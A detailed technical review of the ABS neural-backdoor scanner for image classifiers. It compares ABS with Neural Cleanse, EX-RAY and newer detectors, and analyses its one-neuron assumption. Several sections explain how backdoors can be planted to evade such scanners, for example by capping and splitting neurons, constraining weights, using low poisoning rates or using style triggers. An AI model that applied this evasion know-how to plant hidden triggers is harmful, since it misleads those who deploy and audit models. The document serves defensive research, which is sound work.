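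Some of the ABS figures don't match the scores they are supposed to average. All seven pixel-space triggers on ImageNet have a REASR of 100%, but the comparison gives 95%. For the traffic sign detector, which Neural Cleanse can't scan, the three scores average 91%, but the comparison gives 100%.

Despite these problems, ABS probably does detect trojaned models better than Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, an ABS cut-off of 85% would have caught most or all of the trojaned models without flagging a benign one, while Neural Cleanse missed more than a quarter of them even with all 50,000 training images. The size of the gap is less reliable, because the test conditions suited ABS. Most of the patches matched ABS's size bound of 6% of the image, and Neural Cleanse starts to fail at about that size. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image,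 40% of those at 6%, and none that were larger.

Giving Neural Cleanse only one image per label also puts it at a disadvantage, since it needs many images. Retuning it helped a little. The best setting for VGG raised detection of pixel-space triggers from 27% to 60%, but lowered the share of benign VGG models that it cleared from 100% to 72%.

The difference in speed depends mostly on the number of labels. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for every label, while ABS does so for ten neurons regardless of the number of labels. With the ten labels of CIFAR-10, the two took almost the same time on ResNet110. With the 43 labels of GTSRB, Neural Cleanse took 14 hours on that architecture and ABS took 26 minutes. On the face recogniser, with 2,622 labels, Neural Cleanse hadn't finished after 96 hours, while ABS took about five hours.

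### Scanning without photos, and scanning strangers' models

Some published models come with no sample images. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues made one artificial image per label by optimizing pixels until the model recognised them as that label, then used them to run ABS on the 23 trojaned NiN models for CIFAR-10. Twenty still had a REASR of 80% or more. The artificial images give their own labels much higher logits than photos do, and ABS sometimes failed to find a trigger strong enough to overcome them. The team doesn't claim that ABS works without images in general, which is sensible because the test covered one architecture and benign NiN models could reach a REASR of 80% in the main experiment.

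Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from the Caffe model zoo, a public collection, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Half of the models predict a person's age group from a photo, and half predict gender. The team tried each reconstructed trigger on 1,000 test images. For one age model, the trigger sent 88% of the images to the group "25–32". For the other 14 age models, the figure was between 11% and 57%. The first model was also less accurate, at 71.2% compared with an average of 75.3% for the others, and the team calls it fairly suspicious, or at least faulty.

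One gender model had a trigger that made it label 86% of the faces "female". This is weaker evidence because the other gender models scored between 55% and 83%, and with only two labels, a trigger that does nothing would score about 50% on a balanced set of faces. Nobody knew whether any of the 30 models was trojaned, so neither finding can count as a success or a false alarm.

### Antlers, beaks and other natural triggers

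Some benign CIFAR-10 models score high because of the antler-like triggers mentioned earlier, which made the models classify images as "deer". Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the classifier learns to treat antlers as strong evidence of a deer, even when someone pastes them onto a truck. A natural trigger is a feature like this, which works as a trigger although no attacker planted it.

Natural triggers are a bigger problem when the scanner also has to look for backdoors that work on only one source class. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet with ten triggers, each of which made the model classify one class as the next (airplanes as cars, cars as birds, and so on). The attack succeeded 93.7% of the time. Each trigger had no effect on nine of the ten classes, so one image per label was no longer enough, and the team added five images per label to test the reconstructed triggers.

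ABS found nine of the ten triggers, all with a REASR of 100%. It missed the one that turned horses into ships, which scored 17%. But "deer" also reached 100% on benign models, again because of antlers. All the scores are multiples of a sixth, so 100% here apparently means six images out of six. A natural feature can reach 100% much more easily on six images of a single class than on images of every class. Because a single model contained all ten triggers, ABS could miss one and still flag the model, but it would have passed a model that had only the horse trigger.

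The problem also occurs with larger images. Liu, Shen and colleagues found a 25 × 25 pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. The problem was worse with TrojAI's artificial traffic signs. Up to 40% of the 552 clean models in round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. In one of these models, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a patch that resembled the symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse misclassified the model as trojaned.

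Whether that is a mistake depends on what "backdoor" means. It is a mistake if the word means something an attacker planted, and every published accuracy figure for these scanners counts it as one. But if a backdoor is any weakness that an attacker can exploit with a reusable patch, the scanner is right about the hummingbirds, since the patch works whether or not anyone intended it to.

Liu, Shen and colleagues take the narrower view. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are useless if they raise constant false alarms, and argue that model makers don't deserve blame for weaknesses they can't avoid. In their view, people can keep using a model with natural triggers if they take precautions, but should not use one that somebody has sabotaged. This distinction makes sense for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier is honest, but is less reassuring to someone who relies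 on the model to control a locked door, since either kind of trigger could fool it.

Telling planted and natural backdoors apart also matters because they may need different repairs. Liu, Shen and colleagues took five trojaned and five benign CIFAR-10 models, stamped the reconstructed triggers on training images, and retrained the models to ignore them. Afterwards, the smallest trigger they could reconstruct had grown from 19 to 97 pixels on average for the planted backdoors, but only from 26 to 60 for the natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point in the trojaned models and by almost 3 in the benign models. Ten models is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a classifier needs natural features such as antlers to recognise deer, while it can classify clean images without a planted trigger such as a yellow square.

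### Filtering the alarms with EX-RAY

EX-RAY, the check described earlier, keeps an alarm only if the trigger works through different channels from those that normally distinguish the two classes. By default, it dismisses a trigger as natural when the two sets share more than 80% of the smaller set's channels. The search for these channels is partly random, so it can find different channels for the same feature. EX-RAY therefore also tests whether each set can produce the other's effect. It treats the trigger as natural if both exchanging the trigger's channels between ordinary cat and bird images swaps the predictions and exchanging the ordinary cat–bird channels switches the trigger's effect on and off.

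The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can make the model classify a cat as a bird by hiding cat features, without adding any bird features. A check that only copied bird features onto cats would keep this false alarm. On the patch models in TrojAI's round 2, one-directional versions of EX-RAY were right 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 88% for the full version.

Liu, Shen and colleagues obtained these results for patches on TrojAI's training sets and a few ImageNet models. The filter results appeared earlier.

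| Test | Trojaned models flagged by ABS | Clean models flagged by ABS | Accuracy | Trojaned models still flagged after EX-RAY | Clean models still flagged after EX-RAY | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 71% | 198 | 19 | 88% |
| Round 3 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 70% | 200 | 46 | 87% |
| Round 4 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 44% | 105 | 53 | 86% |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 71% | 7 | 0 | 100% |

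Calling every model clean would have been right 67% of the time in rounds 2 and 3 and 78% of the time in round 4. ABS alone was barely more accurate than that in rounds 2 and 3 and far less accurate in round 4. As with the filters, the settings were deliberately loose, here with a generous limit on trigger size. The planted patches in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the team raised the limit to 3,200 to cover them all, ABS could flag over 400 of the 552 clean models because of natural triggers. An unfiltered scan can avoid many of these false alarms only with a lower limit, which would miss large planted triggers.

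TrojAI's test sets are a stricter test, because IARPA ran the scanners on its own server and the teams didn't know which models were trojaned. Each scanner gives a probability that a model is trojaned, and the loss for that model is −ln(p), where p is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time gives an average loss of 0.693. The programme's target was half of that, 0.3465.

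| Round | Loss, ABS alone | Loss, ABS with EX-RAY | AUC, ABS alone | AUC, ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.324 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.322 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. In round 4, ABS alone was close to that level and so overconfident that assigning every model a 50% chance of being trojaned would have scored better. ABS combined with EX-RAY met the target in all three rounds, ranking first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. The team had tuned the combination on training sets built the same way as the test sets, which a defender can't do for a model from an unknown source.

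EX-RAY fails when planted and natural features are alike. In the earlier model with the red and white borders, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY confused it with the border and labeled the model clean. The opposite error occurred in a clean model with two nearly identical classes. Almost any small disturbance could change the model's prediction from one class to the other, and because the disturbance didn't look like the real difference between the classes, EX-RAY left the model flagged as trojaned.

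An attacker can aim for this overlap. Liu, Shen and colleagues cut pieces out of a dog picture and used them as triggers for the label "dog", training ten CIFAR-10 models for each piece. ABS and EX-RAY together caught all ten models when the piece had 80 or 120 pixels, eight when it had 160, and five when it had 200. But the 200-pixel piece also made clean models label 70% of images "dog". The team concludes that such an attack is hardly meaningful, since it's almost the same as pasting a dog onto the picture. That is fair, but it also means that anyone could mount a similar attack on the clean models that EX-RAY passes.

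### ABS beside other scanners

The TrojAI models allow a better comparison between ABS and Neural Cleanse than the 2019 one, because both scanners are scored on the same measure. On round 2's patch models, Neural Cleanse caught 71% of the trojaned models and flagged 60% of the clean ones, while ABS caught 92% and flagged 39%. The two sets of trojaned models differed slightly in size, and ABS's developers ran both tests, but they hadn't built the models. A scanner from another competitor, SRI, was right 86% of the time without EX-RAY, well above ABS alone, but it was trained on 800 example models, whereas ABS needs none.

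ABS does not clearly outperform other scanners on more elaborate attacks. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a butterfly next to a cat. A reflection attack overlays a faint second image, like a reflection in glass. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of trojaned and clean models, ABS classified 58% of models correctly for composite attacks and 55% to 65% for reflection attacks. Six other scanners, including Neural Cleanse, scored between 50% and 73%. Adding EX-RAY raised ABS to between 80% and 85%, largely because EX-RAY rejected some false alarms, which made it possible to search for larger triggers.

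Outside groups have published few direct tests of ABS on ordinary backdoors. The tests by Dhonthi and colleagues and in the Utrecht thesis, both discussed earlier, compared ABS with the researchers' own methods, so the researchers had a stake in the result. *BadBone* (2026), a more recent paper, tests ABS on attacks against backbones, which are general-purpose models that other people adapt to their own tasks. Neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse detected these attacks. Some of the attacks are untargeted, meaning the trigger causes errors without forcing one chosen label, and ABS isn't designed to find those. The result is therefore of little use for judging how well ABS detects ordinary patch triggers.

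*BadBone* also points to a practical reason why ABS is rarely used as a baseline: the ABS developers say the released version works only on CIFAR-10, although the competition version handles TrojAI's models. Another reason is the computation required. *DeBUGCN* (2025), which introduces a different detector, describes ABS's results as very promising but the method as computationally intensive on large networks. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, including Neural Cleanse but not ABS, in more than 3,000 experiments. They chose defences with public, runnable code and generally preferred newer ones.

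*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still lists neuron stimulation as one of four main families of detectors for finished models, but its comparison doesn't include a detector from that family. The comparison covers 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models, with 12 architectures and both pixel-space and feature-space triggers, so it gives a good idea of how current detectors perform when the models vary.

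| Detector | Needs images? | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 45% | 14% | Over 24 hours on the largest data set |
| FeatureRE | Yes | 44% | 13% | 3.7 hours |
| DF-TND | No | 22% | 10% | 2.8 hours |
| FreeEagle | No | 38% | 12% | 10 minutes |
| MM-BD | No | 39% | 21% | 8 minutes |
| DQ | No | 64% | 11% | Under 1 millisecond |
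| BARBIE | No | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours |
| DFBScanner | No | 97% | 1% | 1 millisecond |

The figure for Neural Cleanse looks like an error, since its results on the four data sets work out to 58%. Even so, most of these detectors missed more than a third of the trojaned models, and BARBIE caught most of them only by also flagging more than half of the clean ones.

DFBScanner, Yu and colleagues' own method, is the exception. It doesn't run the network, and only checks whether one label's weights and biases in the final layer are unusual in any of several ways, such as a high average weight or a high bias. This makes it fast, but its accuracy depends on preparation that ABS doesn't need. Yu and colleagues chose the measurements and cut-offs using 160 clean and 864 trojaned models with the same data sets and architectures as the test models. On a larger collection of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean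 models, DFBScanner still caught 97% of the trojaned models, but the share of clean models it flagged rose to 4%, and to 7% on CIFAR-10.

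## The one-neuron assumption

ABS can find a backdoor only if stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal it, and Liu and colleagues say so openly.

For a more exact version, let Z_i(v, x) be label i's logit when the defender runs a clean image x and sets one neuron to the value v. A trojaned model with target label t meets the assumption if some neuron has a range of values v for which

Z_t(v, x) > Z_i(v, x) for every other label i and nearly every clean image x.

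The neuron can be in any layer the defender scans, so a backdoor breaks the assumption only if no neuron in those layers passes this test. For ABS to reconstruct a trigger, some change to the image must also move the neuron into that range.

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) similarly describes the assumption as one neuron being able to send every validation image to the target label by itself. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a strong correlation between one neuron and the backdoor, which is a weaker condition, even though Ma helped develop ABS. Two neurons could both become more active every time the trigger appears, and so correlate perfectly with the backdoor, even if neither could force the label alone.

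### One neuron, any of several, or several together

A network can store a backdoor in three ways. In the made-up examples below, neurons a and b have activations of 0 on clean images, and the trigger raises both to 7. The highest logit among the other labels is 10, so the network predicts the target label only if its logit is above 10.

| Encoding | Target label's logit | Only a at 7 | Only b at 7 | Both at 7 |
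|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single: one neuron suffices | 2a | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Redundant: any of several suffices | 2a + 2b | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Distributed: several suffice only together | 3 · relu(a + b − 10) | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only the distributed encoding threatens the assumption. Redundancy helps a defender who stimulates neurons, since finding either a or b is enough. For a defender who prunes neurons, redundancy is the harder case, since removing a disables the distributed backdoor but not the redundant one.

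A backdoor that involves many neurons is therefore not necessarily distributed. Liu and colleagues found, on average, 2 to 8 compromised neurons among a model's top ten candidates. Any one of them led to a working trigger, which fits the redundant encoding. The true numbers may be higher, because ABS didn't try to reconstruct triggers from neurons outside the top ten. Some of the neurons may also be in successive layers, each passing on the same signal.

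These counts show that each neuron was a good enough guide to a trigger, but they don't quite prove that each could force the label alone. ABS tests a reconstructed trigger by stamping it on images, and the stamp may change the activations of other neurons as well as the suspect one. In practice, ABS only needs the neuron to guide it to a trigger, which fits another statement by Liu and colleagues, that one compromised neuron is enough to "disclose" the backdoor.

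### Two places where the scan can fail

The distributed example in the table, Z = 3 · relu(a + b − 10), passes the first half of the scan but fails the second. If the defender holds b at 0 and raises a, Z stays at 0 until a reaches 10, then climbs by 3 per unit. At a = 14, Z reaches 12, the same logit the trigger produces. Stimulation therefore marks a as suspicious, although the trigger never raises a above 7.

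ABS then has to find an image that activates a. Suppose that some patterns raise a to 8 while leaving b at 0, and that no image raises a further. The target label wins only if a exceeds about 13.3, so no image can produce that label through a alone, although stimulation could. The search rewards a high value of a and penalises changes in b, so it will settle on a pattern with a = 8 and b = 0 rather than the real trigger, which scores worse on both counts. The resulting patch leaves Z at 0, its REASR is low, and ABS dismisses a neuron that was part of the backdoor.

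If every pattern that raised a also raised b, the search would find the trigger, because pushing a up to 7 would bring b to 7 as well. Liu and colleagues treat confounding as a mark of benign neurons, but in this case it would help the defender.

The later competition version of ABS, which according to Liu also rewards a higher logit for the target label, is more likely to succeed on this network. If the two rewards have equal weight and the penalties are small, the misleading pattern scores 8 + 0 = 8, while the real trigger scores 7 + 12 = 19.

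A small change to the network makes stimulation itself fail. Let cap(a) be a or 5, whichever is smaller, and let

Z = 3 · relu(cap(a) + cap(b) − 6).

However far the defender raises a, it contributes at most 5, less than the 6 needed before Z starts to rise.

| Test | a | b | Z without caps | Z with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image with the trigger | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
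| Stimulate a | 14 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Stimulate a much harder | 100 | 0 | 270 | 0 |
| Best pattern for raising a alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With caps, the stimulation curves for a and b are flat, so neither neuron has any elevation or becomes a candidate. A better trigger search wouldn't help, because ABS would never start one from these neurons. In both networks, the defender gets a low REASR and can't tell from it whether the scan failed at stimulation or at reconstruction.

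### The backdoor has to stay distributed in every layer

A ReLU network can build the cap easily, since cap(a) = relu(a) − relu(a − 5) whenever a is at least 0. But the formula for Z contains another neuron. Call it g:

g = relu(cap(a) + cap(b) − 6), so Z = 3g.

The trigger raises g from 0 to 4, and stimulating g to 4 makes Z equal 12. A defender who scans g's layer would find an ordinary compromised neuron, since g is sufficient alone and the trigger can raise it to the required value. The backdoor is distributed across neurons in an earlier layer and becomes concentrated in g.

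An attacker has to prevent this concentration in every layer to evade a full scan. For example, the attacker could replace g with 100 copies that each have a hundredth of its weight. The trigger would still raise every copy to 4 and Z to 12, but one copy alone would have to reach 400 to have the same effect. If the defender skips layers to save time, the attacker only has to prevent the concentration in the layers that are scanned.

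Abbasi and colleagues use a separate category for attacks that spread their signature over several layers or over global properties such as style. One of their examples is the warping attack WaNet. A signature that appears in many layers could still pass through one sufficient neuron in one of them, so a defender can't tell from the category alone whether the one-neuron assumption fails.

### A scattered patch can still have a single neuron

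A trigger's appearance on the image is a poor guide to how the network stores it. One of the five patches in the ABS experiments consisted of several separate pieces. Liu and colleagues trained 22 models with it, and the average REASR was 100% for every combination of architecture and data set. It was no harder to recover than a solid patch. ABS did slightly worse on one of the solid patches, an irregular red shape, with a REASR of 90% on both CIFAR-10 ResNets.

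This makes sense given the training data. The pieces always appeared together in the poisoned images, so the network could either add up the evidence from all of them in one later neuron or rely on only one piece. Nothing in the data penalised either solution.

Gao and colleagues, in their review of backdoor attacks, say that a spread-out trigger easily bypasses ABS. They cite *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), in which ABS missed a backdoor that needed both a red square and a yellow triangle. This trigger differs from the multi-piece patch because neither shape activated the backdoor on its own. Requiring both shapes pushes the network to combine two signals, whereas separating the pieces of a patch doesn't. Even then, a neuron like g could combine them, so the backdoor isn't necessarily distributed in every layer.

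### Training a backdoor so that no neuron stands out

Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They trained CIFAR-10 models on the usual mixture of clean and poisoned images, but added a second loss that discouraged any neuron from standing out. They tried three versions of this loss:

- the standard deviation of the activations within a layer, so that neurons would have to share the work
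- the average squared difference between activations on clean and triggered images
- the largest such squared difference, to restrain the neuron that responds most

They increased the weight on the added loss until accuracy on clean images fell by more than three percentage points or the added loss was close to zero. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. The table gives the highest and lowest values of the added loss among the models they trained.

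| Loss | NiN | VGG | ResNet110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within a layer | 3.39 to 0.19 | 2.86 to 0.80 | 60.5 to 25.0 |
| Average squared difference | 4.89 to 0.18 | 8.67 to 6.49 | 38.99 to 5.21 |
| Largest squared difference | 0.13 to 0.00 | 0.65 to 0.01 | 0.25 to 0.00 |

ABS detected all of these models, but only when it reconstructed triggers from the top 40 candidate neurons instead of the top ten. The attacks had pushed the compromised neurons down the ranking.

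This is evidence that ABS can withstand some attempts at evasion, but it is weaker evidence that distributed backdoors are hard to build, because none of the three losses requires one. A network can shrink a neuron's activation and enlarge the weights that follow it without changing the neuron's effect on the output. For example, if the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 50 and the neuron's weight to the target label is 0.3, the logit rises by 15. If training divides the activation by 10 and multiplies the weight by 10, the trigger raises the activation by only 5, but the logit still rises by 15. The squared difference drops from 2,500 to 25, but the neuron is as sufficient as before. Liu and colleagues don't report whether their networks did this, but it would explain how the largest difference could fall almost to zero while the attack kept working.

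The added loss also had little effect in some cases. For VGG, the average squared difference fell by only a quarter before the team stopped. A more direct attack would stimulate single neurons during training and penalise any rise in the target label's logit, which is what ABS measures. Liu and colleagues left more sophisticated attacks to future work, and later researchers have built backdoors that evade single-neuron scans.

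Searching 40 candidates instead of ten also takes longer. At the speeds given earlier, trigger reconstruction on ResNet110 would go from about 17 minutes to 67. The larger search also raises the risk of false alarms. If each candidate in a benign model had a 2% chance of producing a convincing trigger, independently of the others, ten candidates would cause a false alarm 18% of the time and 40 would cause one 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues give no scores for benign models with 40 candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how well ABS separates trojaned models from benign ones at that setting. A defender with an unfamiliar model also can't know whether 40 candidates are enough.

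### Why ABS doesn't simply test groups

A defender could scan for a distributed backdoor by stimulating several neurons at once. Liu and colleagues say that this would take little extra programming but would create far more possibilities to check. A model with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Each group also needs more samples, because the defender has to try combinations of values. With 20 values per neuron, a pair has 400 combinations and a triple has 8,000.

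The times below assume that scanning single neurons takes 35 seconds, as it did for the small NiN model on CIFAR-10, and that the time grows in proportion to the number of runs.

| Neurons stimulated together | Groups | Runs per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 499,500 | 200 million | 4 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 1.3 trillion | 74 years |

The defender could test only groups within the same layer. If the 1,000 neurons formed ten layers of 100, this would cut the time to about ten hours for pairs and 260 days for triples. Testing pairs is feasible in a small model, but the defender doesn't know how many neurons the backdoor needs, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from all 1,000.

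The defender could reduce computation by testing only combinations of neurons that each have some effect alone. This would work on the constructed network without caps, where a and b each raise the logit if the defender pushes them far enough. It would fail on the capped network, because neither neuron has a visible effect until the other is active.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives credit for joint effects by averaging how much a player adds to every possible group of the other players. In the capped network, with the trigger's activations, a adds nothing when b is absent and 12 when b is present, so its Shapley value is 6, and so is b's. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) applies this measure to neurons to decide which ones to prune. An exact calculation needs a result for every possible group, so the method estimates the values. The method also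 needs images with the trigger, so it first reconstructs a trigger. It can therefore identify which neurons work together once the defender has a trigger, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding one.

Liu and colleagues tested building one trigger from all of a model's compromised neurons, and they cite this test as a sign that ABS could handle several neurons. Rewarding the sum of the neurons' activations does address one of the two failures above. In the network without caps, the misleading pattern has a sum of 8 + 0 = 8 and the real trigger has a sum of 7 + 7 = 14, so a search given both neurons would favour the real trigger.

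But each neuron in that test already worked alone, so the test shows only that the search still works when the defender gives it a group. Liu and colleagues name finding a group whose members look harmless one by one as the remaining challenge. A sum can also mislead the search. If some pattern could raise a to 20 while leaving b at 0, it would score higher than the trigger, even though the capped network would not respond to it.

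### One trigger per label, working on every class

ABS also assumes that each target label has only one trigger and that this trigger works on every class. The argument that a backdoor should leave a compromised neuron depends on the trigger being uniform. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks that need a combination of triggers. Li and colleagues object that triggers in real attacks may vary, since an attacker can randomize the trigger's pattern and position each time.

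ABS seems able to detect some backdoors that have several triggers for the same label, although Gao and colleagues conclude that it can't. If three different stickers all lead to "car" and each has its own neuron, all three neurons pass the stimulation test, and ABS needs to find only one of them to flag the model. Detection is harder with a large and varied set of triggers, where no single neuron responds strongly enough to stand out.

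The ranking uses a neuron's lowest elevation, so the assumption that the trigger works on every class matters. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker may accept a trigger that works on, say, 80% of inputs. Suppose that stimulating the compromised neuron also has almost no effect on the other 20%. With ten CIFAR-10 images, nine of which count towards the score, the chance that all nine respond is about 13%. In most scans, at least one image would therefore reduce the neuron's score to almost zero.

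A backdoor that works on only one source class poses the same problem and resembles a distributed backdoor. Suppose neuron t responds to the trigger, neuron s is at 7 on stop signs and at 0 on everything else, and the target label's logit is 3 · relu(cap(t) + cap(s) − 6). On a yield sign, stimulating t has no effect, however strongly it is done. On a stop sign, s is already active, so the defender needs to stimulate only t, and raising it to 7 gives a logit of 12. ABS would still give t a score of 0 because of the yield sign. Scoring each source class separately would expose t, but it would also make candidates of benign neurons that can force a label from just one class.

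## When a backdoor is spread over many neurons

The capped network shows that a distributed backdoor is possible, but not that training produces one. Since 2019, researchers have reported several kinds of trained backdoor that ABS misses, usually explaining the misses by saying that the backdoor is spread over many neurons. This explanation is hard to confirm because ABS gives the same low REASR whichever step of the scan fails.

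### Small patches at lower poisoning rates

The most worrying result for ABS involves the simplest attack. Qiu and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a white square or triangle in one corner as the trigger. The trigger covered 3.5% of the image, well within ABS's usual 6% size bound, and worked on images of every class. They poisoned 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training images, and trained a clean model for each combination of architecture and data set. The attack succeeded over 99% of the time in every trojaned model.

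ABS missed the backdoor at the two lower poisoning rates, 11% and 1.5%. Qiu and colleagues ran the released code, which flags a model if its highest REASR is above 88%. At both rates, the scores were nearly the same as those of the clean models, so a lower cut-off wouldn't have helped. The scores matched the near-perfect ones in the ABS paper only at 50% poisoning. Few attackers would poison that much of the data, since a few percent, or even less than 1%, is usually enough.

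This conflicts with the original evaluation, where ABS seemed to work on models with 1%, 9% and 50% poisoning. Qiu and colleagues note that the ABS paper gives a single score for the three poisoning rates, and they suspect it may be the best of the three. If it is an average, the two sets of results differ greatly. Qiu and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 models scored 58% for VGG16 and 21% for ResNet18. If one in three trojaned models had scored 100% and the other two had scored like clean ones, the averages would have been 72% and 47%. The published CIFAR-10 scores were 98% for VGG and 100% for the ResNets.

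The original evidence also covers many more models, provided that the scores include all of them. It has 98 small-image models with 1% or 9% poisoning, compared with eight low-rate models in the re-evaluation. Coarse scoring can't explain the gap either, because it could inflate the scores of a few models but not dozens. If the CIFAR-10 scores are based on ten images, a patch that works on 70% of all images would still score 90% or more about 15% of the time.

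Both teams may be right about their own models, because the way a network stores a backdoor depends on how it was trained. Veldanda and Garg showed this for Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. It had worked on a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, but failed on the same backdoor after they changed the training settings, because clean images now activated the backdoor neurons too. Veldanda and colleagues found several such models, in which pruning the shared neurons greatly reduced accuracy and retraining couldn't restore it. These results show that success on one team's models may not carry over to another's, although sharing neurons with ordinary features is different from spreading over many neurons.

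Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning changes a few neurons drastically, while lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons that have to act together. They didn't test this explanation. They report REASR scores, but not which neurons ABS ranked highly or what happened when it stimulated them. The compromised neurons might simply have ranked below the top ten, as they did in the ABS developers' evasion tests, where checking 40 candidates was enough.

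Their results for Neural Cleanse are another reason for doubt. They planted the same small triggers in four deeper architectures on both data sets, and Neural Cleanse distinguished the trojaned model from the clean one in only one of the eight cases. In the deeper networks, the patches it reconstructed looked more like the target class than like the trigger. Neural Cleanse makes no assumption about single neurons, so a search can evidently miss a plain patch for reasons unrelated to the backdoor being spread over many neurons.

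Qiu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice. The competition version of ABS caught most of the patch-trojaned models in TrojAI (though its search also rewards the target label directly), and the 2025 measurements described earlier found prominent backdoor neurons under most common attacks. The re-evaluation does show that the released program can miss a very ordinary backdoor, so a clean result from it is weak evidence of safety.

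### Weights close to a clean model's

Qiu and colleagues also tested a backdoor that barely changes the network. They trained it into a clean model while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. They poisoned half of the training images, a rate at which ABS could detect their ordinary backdoors.

| Data set and model | Attack success rate | Highest REASR, clean model | Highest REASR, trojaned model |
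|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 99.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 99.8% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 99.9% | 32.7% | 31.2% |

The clean and trojaned scores differ by less than two percentage points, and for both VGG16 models, the trojaned version scored lower. The two networks in each pair are so similar that ABS probably picked much the same neurons and reconstructed similar natural features.

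One neuron can still come to respond strongly to the trigger despite the limit on the weights, so Qiu and colleagues are only partly right that the limit forces the backdoor to use many neurons. A late VGG16 channel can have 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 incoming weights. If the trigger raises each input by 0.5, increasing every weight by 0.01 raises the sum by about 23.

A neuron's effect on the output is harder to change. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has no link to the target label, its new weight can be at most 0.01, so it would need an activation of 1,000 to raise that label's logit by 10. The backdoor therefore has to use neurons that already favour the target label, or add up small contributions from many. This makes spreading a more convincing explanation here than for the ordinary patches, although nobody has measured whether any single neuron in these models could force the label.

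### Triggers that need two shapes

Veldanda and Garg planted the backdoor mentioned earlier, which needs both a red square and a yellow triangle, in a CIFAR-10 model. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, and ABS missed it.

This is a single result because Veldanda and Garg could get ABS only as a finished program that worked on CIFAR-10 and one architecture, so they couldn't try it on their eight other attacks. They report that it failed, but they don't give a REASR or say which neurons it examined.

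The attack is also outside the scope of ABS, because Liu and colleagues had excluded triggers that combine several others. The result doesn't contradict their paper, but it still matters to defenders. Attackers have no reason to stay within that scope, and adding a second shape takes very little skill.

Other defences did no better on this model. Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate at 99.6%, and Neural Cleanse left it at 99.8%, even though Veldanda and Garg gave it the target label. Neural Cleanse doesn't depend on single neurons, so, as with the ordinary patches, the trigger may just be hard to reconstruct.

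*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) cites a finding from the *NNoculation* work that two neurons became responsible for the backdoor when the trigger had two parts. The backdoor could be distributed across both neurons, or it could just be redundant, in which case stimulation should find it.

Sarkar and colleagues overlook this difference in discussing their own attacks, which use face-editing filters and facial expressions as triggers. They couldn't run the released program on faces, so they argued that ABS would fail, partly because several neurons in the second-to-last layer responded strongly in all eight of their models. But ABS worked well in its original tests on models with several compromised neurons. Their other arguments are stronger. The face filters changed at least 77% of the image, while the largest patch in the ABS tests covered 25%. Their triggers also worked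 on only one source class.

### Styles instead of colours

The best evidence of spreading comes from *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Three of the four researchers also developed ABS, so they are unlikely to have run the scanner badly. Their trigger was a learned change of style, made by a separate network that repaints photos to look as if they were taken at sunrise.

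ABS at first flagged five of the team's nine trojaned models. After the team retrained the models to stop relying on simple features of the style, ABS flagged none.

| Data set and model | Attack success rate after poisoning | Neurons that gave ABS a trigger before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 97.8% | 1 | Missed |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98.0% | 4 | Missed |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 98.5% | 2 | Missed |
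| GTSRB, NiN | 99.7% | 3 | Missed |
| GTSRB, VGG | 98.9% | 5 | Missed |
| GTSRB, ResNet32 | 99.9% | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 85.2% | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-Face, ResNet50 | 92.0% | Missed | Missed |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 99.0% | Missed | Missed |

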